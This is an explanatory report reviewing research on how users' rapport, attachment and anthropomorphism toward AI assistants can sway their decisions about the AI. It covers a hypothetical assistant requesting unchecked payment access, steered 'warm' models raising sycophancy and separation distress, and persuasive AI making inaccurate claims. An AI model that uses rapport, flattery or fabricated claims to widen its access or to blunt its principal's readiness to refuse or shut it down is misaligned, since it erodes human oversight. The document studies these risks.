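# Rapport, attachment and anthropomorphism as sources of AI influence over the people in charge

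## What does it mean for an AI to have influence through a relationship?

People who talk to an AI system regularly often come to like it, rely on it or think of it as a person. An AI has influence through a relationship when such a bond changes what a person believes, permits or does beyond what the AI's arguments and past performance would justify. Social scientists have studied one-sided bonds with broadcasters since the 1950s and social responses to computers since the 1990s. The subject is newer in AI safety, where it matters because many plans for keeping AI under control give a person the power to refuse it, correct it or switch it off, and that person may have grown fond of it.

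The person in charge of an AI system is usually called its principal, meaning the person or organisation that the system acts for and that can instruct, correct or stop it. A user can be a principal, and so can an overseer in the company that runs the system or the developer that trained it.

### A request for access

Suppose the manager of a small building firm has worked with an AI assistant for seven months. The assistant reads her email and calendar, drafts her letters and prepares payments to suppliers, which she checks and approves herself. It remembers that her son is sitting exams and asks how they went. Then it asks for wider access to her accounts, so that it can send email in her name and pay suppliers without waiting for her. It explains that last month four payments went out late because they sat in her approval queue, and two suppliers charged penalties. Now suppose an identical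 message comes from a system she has never used, which a vendor has connected to the same records for a trial. She grants the assistant's request but refuses the new system's. What could justify the difference?

Someone who has worked with an AI assistant may have reasons to trust it more than a new one that have nothing to do with fondness. If she has checked 300 of its payments and found no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 1%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb (divide three by the number of trials). She has no such figure for the new assistant. She may also know who runs the old one, what its logs record and who pays if something goes wrong.

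However, the assistant earned this record by drafting payments that a human checked, and it is now asking to make payments that nobody checks. Three hundred clean drafts are weak evidence of how it would handle a fraudulent email with new bank details for a supplier. The record also belongs to a particular version of the software. If the developer replaced the underlying model last week but kept the name, the tone and the stored memories, much of the evidence no longer applies, though the manager may well be just as fond of the assistant.

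Other reasons, which she might not say aloud, are that refusing feels rude after seven months, that the assistant was kind to ask about the exams, and that it might be disappointed. These would make her just as inclined to agree if the assistant's record were terrible, which is a good sign that they shouldn't affect her decision.

Relationship-neutral evaluation means judging a claim or request only on its content and the relevant evidence, including the source's track record, and not on the bond with the source. A neutral manager may still trust the old assistant more than the other system, even much more, if the extra trust comes from the evidence. Most formal models of AI incentives assume a human who judges this way.

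The manager can roughly test herself by handing the whole file (the request, the logs, the error counts, the contract) to a colleague who has never spoken to the assistant. If the colleague refuses the request and she would agree to it, her bond with the assistant may be influencing her decision. The difference could also come from things she has learned in seven months that never reached the file, such as how the assistant reacts to an odd-looking invoice. A manager can also be biased against the assistant. If she finds its chirpy tone unbearable, she might refuse a request that the evidence supports.

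In this case, the assistant makes both a claim and a request. The claim, that late payments cost the manager money, is something she can believe or doubt. A request is for an action, a permission or a resource, in this case access. A bond can lead her to grant a request without changing her beliefs. She might estimate the risk exactly as she did before and still agree because saying no feels unkind. An experiment that measured only her beliefs would miss this effect. Her stated trust would be a poor guide too, so researchers also look at reliance, meaning whether a person follows an AI's advice in an actual decision.

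Principals have reason to stay neutral toward an AI assistant even if neutrality seems cold, because they often act for others who have no bond with the assistant and would bear part of any loss. People who trust a friend completely still don't give that friend signing authority over their firm's bank account, because the money is not only theirs. Many would say that a friend deserves some benefit of the doubt, and that someone who audits her friends is not much of a friend. People disagree about whether an AI could ever be owed the same, but the reason for neutrality applies here even if it could.

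Influence through a relationship is not always harmful. A patient who takes good medical advice because she likes her doctor is better off for it. We can measure the bond's effect by comparing a person's response to an AI with the response they would give if they evaluated the request neutrally. Whether that effect is harmful depends on what the AI is asking for.

### Liking, attachment and the impression of a person

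"Bond" can mean several things that don't always occur together. Rapport is a sense of ease, mutual attention and liking that grows in conversation, sometimes within minutes. The manager has rapport with her assistant if the Monday exchange is pleasant. Attachment is a lasting emotional bond that leads people to seek contact and feel distress at separation. The manager is attached to her assistant if she opens the app on holiday for no particular reason and minds when the vendor announces that it will retire the assistant.

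Not all researchers use these terms this way. *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure*, a report on an online experiment, defines emotional attachment as an immediate inclination to continue the interaction, which is closer to rapport as defined here. A finding about "attachment" after one short chat may therefore have little bearing on the effects of seven months of interaction. The paper also treats closeness, anthropomorphism, trust and the feeling of being understood as separate constructs, even when they rise together.

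Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Perceived personhood is the further belief or impression that an AI is someone whose wishes or welfare count, whether or not that is true. A person who says the office printer hates them is anthropomorphising it, but would still scrap it without guilt. In the case of the access request, if the old assistant's wishes count, the newcomer's presumably do too, since the two are much the same kind of thing. That might be a reason to treat both considerately, but it is no reason to give one of them access to the bank account.

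Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that the user's perception of being in a relationship gives the interaction its significance, so whether the AI feels anything in return matters less than one might expect. They take three common features of relationships from human psychology: each party's behaviour affects the other's outcomes, replacing either party would change the relationship's character, and past exchanges shape later ones. The manager's assistant, which remembers her work and her family, can give the impression of all three, while the newcomer has had no chance to. An AI can also invite a bond by claiming feelings, disclosing things about itself or showing signs of personal interest, and the question about the exams is a mild example of such relationship-seeking behaviour.

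### Where the ideas come from

The oldest of these ideas is parasocial interaction, a term Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced in 1956 to describe how audiences came to feel that they knew the people they watched on television. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a paper on personalised AI agents, takes up their phrase "seeming face-to-face relationship". Early writers used "parasocial interaction" and "parasocial relationship" interchangeably. According to *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media*, researchers now reserve "parasocial relationship" for a bond that lasts after the programme ends and is defined by the performer's inability to return it.

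The term "parasocial" fits chatbots awkwardly because AI agents can "talk back", as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) puts it. They answer, adapt and often remember, so a 2025 review by Liu, discussed in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, warned against applying the concept to them uncritically. *From virtual attachments to real-world fertility desires*, a study of bonds with game characters, notes that the Cambridge Dictionary nevertheless widened its definition of "parasocial" in September 2025 to include artificial intelligence. A workable compromise is to call a bond parasocial when a person feels a relationship with a party that does not return it in the way a person would.

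An AI can ask one person, by name, for access to her email, give a reason drawn from her own records and answer her doubts as she raises them. A television host can only address the whole audience, for example to ask for donations. The older research on audiences is therefore a weaker guide to how people respond to an AI's requests than to how they feel about it.

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules, largely by turning the user's own words into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and, he wrote, surely knew that it was merely a computer program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Kirk and colleagues retell the story as a sign of how little intelligence a machine needs to evoke attachment. It is one anecdote, and she may have wanted privacy as people do when writing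 a diary, without believing that anything was listening. But it suggests that people can confide in a program even when they know how it works.

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass turned this kind of observation into an experimental programme. They claimed that people's dealings with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural, just like interactions in real life", and called this the media equation. The associated research is known as "computers are social actors". In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, in effect being polite to it. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, summarise the proposed explanation, which is that only humans showed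 rich social behaviour for thousands of years, so a few cues, such as language, interactivity and a role that humans traditionally fill, are enough to trigger a social response without reflection.

Hardly anyone in such experiments would have said that the computer had feelings to hurt. So people can treat a computer socially without believing that it is like a person, and a manager who insists that her assistant is "just software" may still find it hard to refuse. Kirk and colleagues add that social cues alone are not enough, because the technology must also seem to be a source of communication and not merely a channel for it. People in the UK spend almost five hours a day on their phones without forming a relationship with the phone, and few feel close to the recommendation algorithms that predict their tastes so well. Kirk and colleagues also point out that most of the experimental evidence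 comes from single sessions, which makes it better evidence about rapport than about attachment.

The media equation accounts for a reaction that nearly everyone has. It says less about why one person sees a mind in the machine where another sees a tool. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo addressed that question in 2007 with a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism:

- Elicited agent knowledge. People know more about humans, beginning with themselves, than about any other kind of agent, and they reason from that knowledge when something brings it to mind. A human voice, a name or a sentence beginning with "I" will do it.
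- Effectance motivation. People want to understand and predict the things around them, and a human-like mind is a handy explanation for behaviour that would otherwise be puzzling. The pull is stronger when the thing is unpredictable or when a lot hangs on predicting it.
- Sociality motivation. People need contact with others. Those who lack it are readier to find a companion in something that is not human.

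A modern assistant scores high on the first factor by design, since it speaks fluently in the first person. It probably also scores high on the second, because few users can explain why it gave one answer and not another. The third depends on the user. On this theory, a manager who works alone all day would be more inclined than a colleague in a noisy office to see the same assistant as a person.

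### How common companion use is

In the largest recent survey, Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, as the third factor would predict. But Gallup's researchers caution that they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI companionship affects people's social lives, or something else explains the link. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so many of those who used AI as a companion must have had one too.

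Adult figures are much lower, at least in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In Pew Research Center's breakdown by purpose, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 4% said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Differences in age, country and question wording must explain part of the gap with Gallup's 33%, so the two numbers cannot be used to compare generations cleanly.

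Survey wording alone can change the adult figure considerably. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users", based on a May 2026 survey. Its broad definition covers anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including entertainment. Only 20% of this group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's number. Within the group, 31% called their chatbot a friend and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. The latter group, between 6% and 7% of adult internet users, is the closest these surveys come to a measure of attachment. One respondent called AI a best friend, while another would drop the current tool for a better one "with zero emotional response".

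The manager of the building firm might not be counted in any of these companion figures, since she got her assistant for invoices. In Pew's survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, nearly ten times the share of all adults who used them for companionship. Kirk and colleagues expect that as assistants take on more of people's tasks, people will rely more on a particular assistant and become more familiar with it, including those who never went looking for company.

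## How does a bond with an AI form, and how strong does it become?

A manager who got an AI assistant for invoices can become attached to it without deciding to. Studies of people who talk to chatbots suggest a rough sequence: the person responds socially to the system's manner, the two exchange personal information, the person begins to feel understood, the conversations become a habit, and eventually losing them would hurt. Not everyone goes through every step, and the later feelings don't always move together, so the sense of being understood can fade while the sadness at parting grows.

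### An experiment with adjustable warmth

People who are inclined to bond with an AI may seek out the warmest ones, so observing users can't show whether warmth causes attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, got round this by randomly assigning people to versions of a single model that differed only in a "dose" of relationship-seeking behaviour. (Hannah Kirk also led the paper on socioaffective alignment discussed above.)

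They used a steering vector to vary how sociable the model was. A steering vector is a direction in the space of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was written to build a relationship, for example by joking or claiming life experiences, and the other was written to avoid one. They trained a vector v that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added at one layer of the network and less likely when subtracted. Steering replaces the model's internal state at that layer, h, with h + λv, where λ sets the strength and direction of the effect. At λ = 0 the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it is at its most sociable, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal.

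Written instructions can also make a model warm or cold, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a change of style midway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of an AI (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 reached the last session. Half discussed their personal lives and half debated UK policy. Half had an AI that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

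Increasing λ also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of λ, from −1.5 to 1.5. The warm versions therefore probably also agreed with people more, which may explain some of the effects.

The trials also included weekly tasks that bear directly on influence, in which participants discussed with the AI a moral dilemma and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues are keeping those results for a separate paper, so the published figures show how a bond forms but not whether people grant more of the AI's requests once it has formed. In a talk on the research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) mentions that an AI might use rapport to persuade someone more effectively, but she presents no test of the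 idea.

### Cues and first impressions

Warmth had its largest effect on liking at the start. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). They did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful in any session. Each week, participants also placed their AI on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend". The relationship-seeking versions scored 14 points closer to "friend", one of the largest effects in the trial, and this gap had appeared by the end of the first week. On average, people still saw their AI as more of a tool.

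As warmth increased, engagement, attachment and the sense of the AI as a friend all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because the AI's displays of emotion and claims about its life put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had been rising. The median 2025 model behaved like Llama at λ = 0.28. Of the five doses in the trial, the closest to this was 0.5, which produced the most attachment. The manager's assistant would therefore not need special design to produce attachment.

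Friendliness may not be the most important cue. *How AI Companionship Develops* includes a survey of 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, two popular companion apps. Respondents reported how human-like, lively, intelligent and safe their companion seemed, how much it could feel, and how much agency it had, meaning the capacity to think, remember, plan and communicate. Each impression predicted a stronger bond on its own, but when all of them were analysed together, only agency consistently predicted the feeling of a parasocial relationship. This is relevant to anyone who deploys AI agents at work, because an assistant that chases suppliers and remembers deadlines shows plenty of agency even if it never makes small talk.

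A survey taken at one moment can't establish whether people grow fond of a companion because they credit it with more agency, or the reverse. The paper's proposed sequence runs from impressions of the AI to parasocial feelings, then to engagement and disclosure, and finally to attachment. When the researchers swapped the two middle steps, about half of the statistical paths still held, so the order remains partly a guess.

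### Self-disclosure and the feeling of being understood

Strangers can quickly become close by trading personal information. In the Fast Friends Procedure, a short exercise psychologists use for this, two people take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran a 15-minute text version with 492 students in Germany. Some answered small-talk questions and others answered "deep-talk" ones, for instance about their most treasured memory. After each answer, they read a partner's reply to the same question, which either a real student or Google's PaLM 2 model playing a fictional student had written in advance.

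Among students who believed their partner was human, the AI's deep-talk replies produced more closeness than the human ones, 4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale. In small talk, the human replies produced more closeness, but the difference was not significant. The AI's deep-talk replies contained more words about the self, emotions and other people. When partners used more of these words, students felt closer to them and disclosed more in return. The AI, PaLM 2, shared treasured memories of people who had never existed. Kleinert and colleagues point out that opening up is risky for a person but not for an AI.

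This is weak evidence that AI is better than people at making friends. The study compares six sets of human replies with six that a single, now outdated model wrote in early 2024, and neither the human writers nor the model had seen anything from the students. Closeness still rose by about a point or more in every condition, so people can begin to feel close to a partner who isn't responding to them.

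The manager knows that her assistant is an AI, so the results for students who were told their partner was an AI are more relevant to her. These students wrote shorter answers and felt less close to their partner (3.72, against 4.17 with a "human" partner), but their closeness still grew during the exercise. AI and human replies scored about the same when labelled as AI, which fits the claim in the paper's full title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". But the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = 0.155), so the evidence for "only" is weaker than the title suggests.

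In the UK trials, participants were comfortable confiding in almost any version of the AI. Their average agreement that they felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts was 68 out of 100, far above their ratings for the other signs of attachment, and a warmer AI raised this by only about 2 points. The topic mattered more, as people who talked about their personal lives were 4 points more comfortable at the start than those who debated policy, and 9 points more by the end.

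Warmth had a larger effect on whether people felt understood, raising it by 10 points. Memory had little or no effect on most measures of attachment, although participants noticed when the AI remembered them. The warm versions also seemed to remember people when they didn't. Among participants whose AI had no memory of them, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised. A month of ten-minute chats may be too short for memory to make a difference, and an assistant that has read seven months of someone's email has far more to remember.

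### Habit and separation

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette they barely enjoy. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this split. The warm AIs became slightly less engaging with every session while the cold ones became slightly more so, and by the twentieth session the warm AIs' advantage had shrunk from 11 points to 4. People also felt less understood over time, by 1.7 points a week across all versions and faster with the warm ones.

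Distress at separation, by contrast, increased. Each week participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 2 points a week for everyone, and somewhat faster with more warmth. On average, it was 6 points higher with the warm versions. People with warm AIs were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, an effect that was absent a month after a single session.

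Participants followed four different paths, which the averages don't show. In 45% of them, liking and wanting rose together, as they might in a new friendship, and in 18% both fell. Another 14% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more person falls into this last group. When a warm AI also discusses personal topics, as companion apps do, the estimate rises to one more person for every 11.

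These labels sound more clinical than the measurements behind them. The study grouped participants only by whether each trend rose or fell, however slightly. It measured "wanting" with the single statement about sadness, and most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose both access to the AI and a job that paid £12 an hour for chatting. Losing the pay could account for some of the sadness and its late rise, but it can't explain why people with warm AIs were sadder, because every group received the same rate.

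The researchers ended by telling participants that the servers would shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately, so that the study would not rely only on what people said about their feelings. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning more. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about half as high after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. People who said goodbye had also reported more sadness at the end of the week's conversations (66 versus 36 out of 100).

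Politeness presumably explains many of the goodbyes after one session, and attachment may explain part of the increase after a month. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The warm AIs also did not receive more goodbyes than the cold ones on average, partly because the coldest version received a surprising number. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to that version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% for the others. Saying goodbye is also very different from resisting a shutdown, which nobody in the trial had the power to prevent.

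The published summary of Gausen's talk calls the findings "addiction-like". Kirk and colleagues are more careful, noting that a larger dose usually deepens an addiction, whereas their strongest dose put people off, and that severe addiction involves continuing despite harm. They suggest that heavy AI use may be more like heavy phone use, which takes time from better things. Their numbers fit this milder description better.

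Some of the bond may also carry over to a different AI. The second part of *How AI Companionship Develops* followed 110 of the surveyed companion users as they chatted once a week with "Study Bot", a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1 with a short instruction to act as an AI companion and listen. Their ratings of Study Bot started fairly close to those of their own companion, fell in the second week and began to recover in the third. By the fourth week, the gap in attachment was about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They still found Study Bot much easier to replace than their own companion, and fewer expected that losing it would trouble them.

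People who had rated their own companion highly also rated Study Bot highly from the first week. This suggests that they brought much of the feeling with them, though the paper treats the bond as developing within a month. Only 84 people were left by the fourth week, and those who disliked the bot had the least reason to stay, so dropout may have raised the later ratings. If feelings do carry over, replacing a familiar assistant would remove less of its influence than one might hope, because the new one would start with some of the goodwill people felt toward the old one.

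### Beliefs about what the AI is

After four weeks, people who had talked to a warm AI rated AI assistants in general 11 points higher on how conscious they seem. The effect on belief that AI really is conscious, can feel emotions or gets upset when insulted was smaller, at 5 points, and most participants still didn't believe these things. A single session had no detectable effect on these beliefs a month later. Kirk and colleagues infer that people need repeated contact before they generalise from one AI to AI as a whole.

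The researchers changed how warm the AI was, and participants' views on machine consciousness shifted with it, even though the conversations gave them little evidence on the question. The warm versions may be right or wrong about having feelings, but their warmth doesn't help determine which.

Attachment is only one kind of bond. The trial's weekly statements mostly concern what the person gets from the AI, such as feeling understood, wanting to talk over problems, and sadness when the conversations end. None of them covers feeling responsible for the AI or wanting to look after it, which is mainly how parents are bound to their children. Someone who feels this way about an AI might find it hard to switch the AI off even if they would hardly miss the conversations, and a scale of separation distress would not measure that.

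### Do lonely people benefit?

The studies disagree most about loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2024 paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports the effect stated in its title. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a more mixed result from a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, by text or with an engaging or a neutral voice. The 981 people who completed the trial were less lonely at the end, on average, but also socialised less with other people. In the UK trial, four weeks with a warm AI made no discernible difference to emotional or social health compared with a cold one.

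These results conflict less than they seem to. If any friendly enough chatbot eases loneliness a little, comparing warm and cold versions might not show the effect. The OpenAI and MIT trial had no group without a chatbot, so loneliness might have fallen anyway. More than 1,500 of the 2,539 people recruited also did not finish, and those who benefited may have been more likely to stay.

Kirk and colleagues also compared their daily users with people who had a single session. Those who debated policy every day finished the month in slightly better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who discussed their personal lives did no better. People were not randomly assigned to daily or single sessions, but the comparison between topics was randomised, and it also slightly favoured policy. Confiding in a general-purpose chatbot may be less good for people than debating policy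 with it.

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The full report of the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025), found this across every mode and type of conversation. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. Those who began the trial lonelier did tend to have more emotional conversations with it.

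The two trials also seem to conflict over whether a more human-like AI creates dependence. In the UK trial, warmth increased attachment. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people using either voice reported less emotional dependence than people using text, once the analysis controlled for time spent, though Fang reports that this advantage shrank at high levels of use. The conflict may arise because the voices, though more human-like than text, were not warmer. Phang and colleagues' automated classifiers found more emotional and relational cues in ChatGPT's text replies than in those of even the engaging voice, so we can't learn much about the effect of warmth from this trial.

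### The heaviest users

Outside the trial, Phang and colleagues ran the same kind of classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations, without any human reading them. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. Even among these users, most rarely or never showed most of the signs of emotional involvement. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of their conversations for a few users. Most users' involvement stayed flat or declined over time, but a small minority's kept growing. In an accompanying survey, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and to mind changes to its voice or personality, though only a minority of either group saw it as a friend.

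The bond is weak for most people but strong for a few. An average effect of 6 points on a sadness scale would hardly worry anyone designing human oversight. The few strong bonds matter more, because a single person may have the authority to approve an AI's requests or switch it off, and that person will often be whoever works with the system most.

Someone who supervises an AI agent all day may spend as many hours with it as the heaviest users do, while talking to it only about work. It isn't clear whether those hours create as much attachment. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, engagement with the AI predicted attachment even after the analysis accounted for how much people disclosed, which hints that a bond can deepen without personal disclosure. But the participants had sought out a companion, and nobody has yet run a comparable study of people who use AI only for work.

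## Do people believe an AI more because they like it or see it as human?

In experiments that hold an AI's arguments constant, a friendly or human-like manner has so far done little to make people believe it. The number of claims it makes matters much more, and so does its record of being right, if people can check that record. But in nearly all of these experiments, participants had started using the AI only minutes earlier, so the results are weak evidence about an assistant someone has worked with for seven months.

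When the building manager's assistant tells her that late payments are costing her money, she might believe it because of its argument, if it shows her the penalty invoices, or because of its track record, if it has usually been right about money. She might also find it hard to doubt because she likes it or because it seems to her like a person. Only liking and perceived humanity count as influence through a relationship. These reasons are hard to tell apart in everyday use, because people tend to grow fond of an assistant that keeps being right. An experiment can separate them by varying one and holding the others fixed, though researchers don't always manage it.

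### Arguments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved opinion by 8 points, and the AI models moved it by about 13, both relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

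The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost by 4 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' own message length and speed, about 55 words per message with a minute and a half between messages. Without these limits, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly.

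Slowing the AI down also made it seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, even as it became less persuasive. If seeming human were a major source of its influence, one would expect it to have become more persuasive. The slower AI gave people less information, making about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat also fell, by 6 or 7 points, so the slowdown did not test the effect of information alone. But the number of claims also predicted persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, accounting for 89% of the variation between them. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect any advantage for AI over humans.

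Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner had made things up, so it would be generous to attribute this persuasion to better arguments. A person could ignore any fondness for an AI, judge it only on what it wrote, and still believe something false because it wrote so much.

The AI was also better at persuading people to give real money. In a separate experiment, people talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. Liking might have played a part here, since people also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

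### Track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from an AI's record. Students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI built on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the AI which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it always defended the right answer with some students and always defended the wrong answer with others.

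In the most demanding version, the AI always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly with 95% confidence on average. Among students who had been shown the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave in to an AI that had been right four times, but only 21% gave in to one that had been wrong four times. Among students who received no feedback, 38% gave in to the AI that had been right and 48% to the one that had been wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Each group had roughly 40 to 60 students, so the percentages are imprecise, but two earlier experiments with other students and questions showed the same pattern.

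People who got no feedback mostly trusted the AI from the first conversation, and only evidence of mistakes reduced trust. Even that evidence had a limited effect in an earlier experiment, where students who had just seen the AI proved wrong four times in a row still adopted its answer 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about, compared with about 40% expected if they had switched by chance.

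The manager gets feedback on her assistant's draft payments because she checks them. She gets far less on its advice to drop a supplier, because she will never find out what would have happened if she had kept that supplier.

Trust based on a record can be written as a probability that the AI is right, which changes with each answer and involves no bond. But the students might also have warmed to the helpful AI over four conversations and followed it partly for that reason. Jones and colleagues checked for this by giving other students a one-line message stating the AI's answer instead of a conversation. With feedback, a good record raised agreement with these messages from 6% to 25%. Conversation was more persuasive overall, but on the main measure the researchers found no sign that it increased the effect of the record. The students seem to have learned that a source was usually right,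 which doesn't require rapport.

The experiments also give a reason to distrust surveys that find people who like an AI believe it more. Students who found out that their AI kept being wrong rated it as less likeable. Since accuracy affected liking, a survey taken afterwards would have found that students who liked the AI more also believed it more, even if liking had no effect on belief.

### Warmth and personal tailoring

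To test whether people believe an AI more because they like it, researchers have to make it more likeable without changing its arguments. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tried this in *Personalized to Persuade*, with 407 people in the UK. Participants read an expert assessment of a new flood barrier for a fictional city, decided whether to approve the budget that the experts recommended, and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant had the same counterarguments for everyone, but it was warm with some participants and neutral with others. For some, it also explained the arguments with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies.

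The plain assistant, neither warm nor tailored, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone or tailoring alone weakened this effect by about 7 points out of 100, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The study found no sign that warmth helped. It also doesn't establish that warmth backfires, because the separate effects of warmth and tailoring only just reached statistical significance and disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers.

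Warmth and tailoring also did not detectably change what people decided. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Many people thus abandoned expert advice, but they heard from the AI last, and the experiment had no group that reconsidered the decision without it.

However, the "warm" assistants were not very different from the neutral ones. They greeted people, praised their questions ("Great question") and added emojis. Participants noticed the difference, but they already rated the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth, and they did not trust the warm ones more, emotionally or otherwise. Yazan and colleagues therefore showed that adding friendly phrases and emojis doesn't make an argument more convincing. They could not show what happens when people come to like an AI, because the warm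 style may not have made people like the assistants more. Training a model to be warm might also change more than its tone, since it can lower the model's accuracy.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had a similar problem with liking but found a large effect from another factor. They asked 240 American investors to rank three real but anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, talk to an AI, and rank them again. The AI, also GPT-5.4, argued for whichever of the six possible rankings the researchers had assigned in advance. For some participants it matched its style to their personality, for instance by using more exclamation marks with extraverts. For some it also tied its arguments to their lives, including their age, income, work, household and values.

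When the AI tied its arguments to people's lives, while using the same evidence, the share who changed their ranking rose from 35% to 59%, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled. Matching its style to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings, but it also didn't make them like the AI more (4.11 against 4.08 on a five-point scale), so this didn't really test whether liking an AI makes it more persuasive.

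Personal relevance did not work by making people like the AI more. People whose AI tailored its arguments liked it no more than others did, and if anything slightly less. The tailoring was also no evidence that a ranking suited the person, though some of it might look like good advice, since someone close to retirement has reason to care more about risk. The researchers had assigned the rankings without regard to who the participants were, and the AI could find something in a person's life that seemed to support whichever ranking it had to defend.

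The effect was also narrower than the headline figure suggests. Participants' ratings of how likely they would be to invest in each company shifted towards the AI's favourite by about the same amount with or without tailoring.

Tailoring most likely worked for investors and not for the flood barrier because income and age are relevant to which shares to buy, whereas a person's hobby is irrelevant to a flood budget. An analogy from gardening might make an explanation longer without giving anyone a reason to agree with it. If that is right, an assistant that has read seven months of the manager's email could have an advantage over a new one because it knows which facts about her life to mention, not because she is fond of it.

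Jones and colleagues do report one result suggesting that liking helps persuasion. Of the strategies persuaders used, flattery was most closely associated with success. But flattery was not randomly assigned, and the success may have led to the flattery, because people who are already coming round to an opinion are easier to compliment on their reasoning.

### Seeming human

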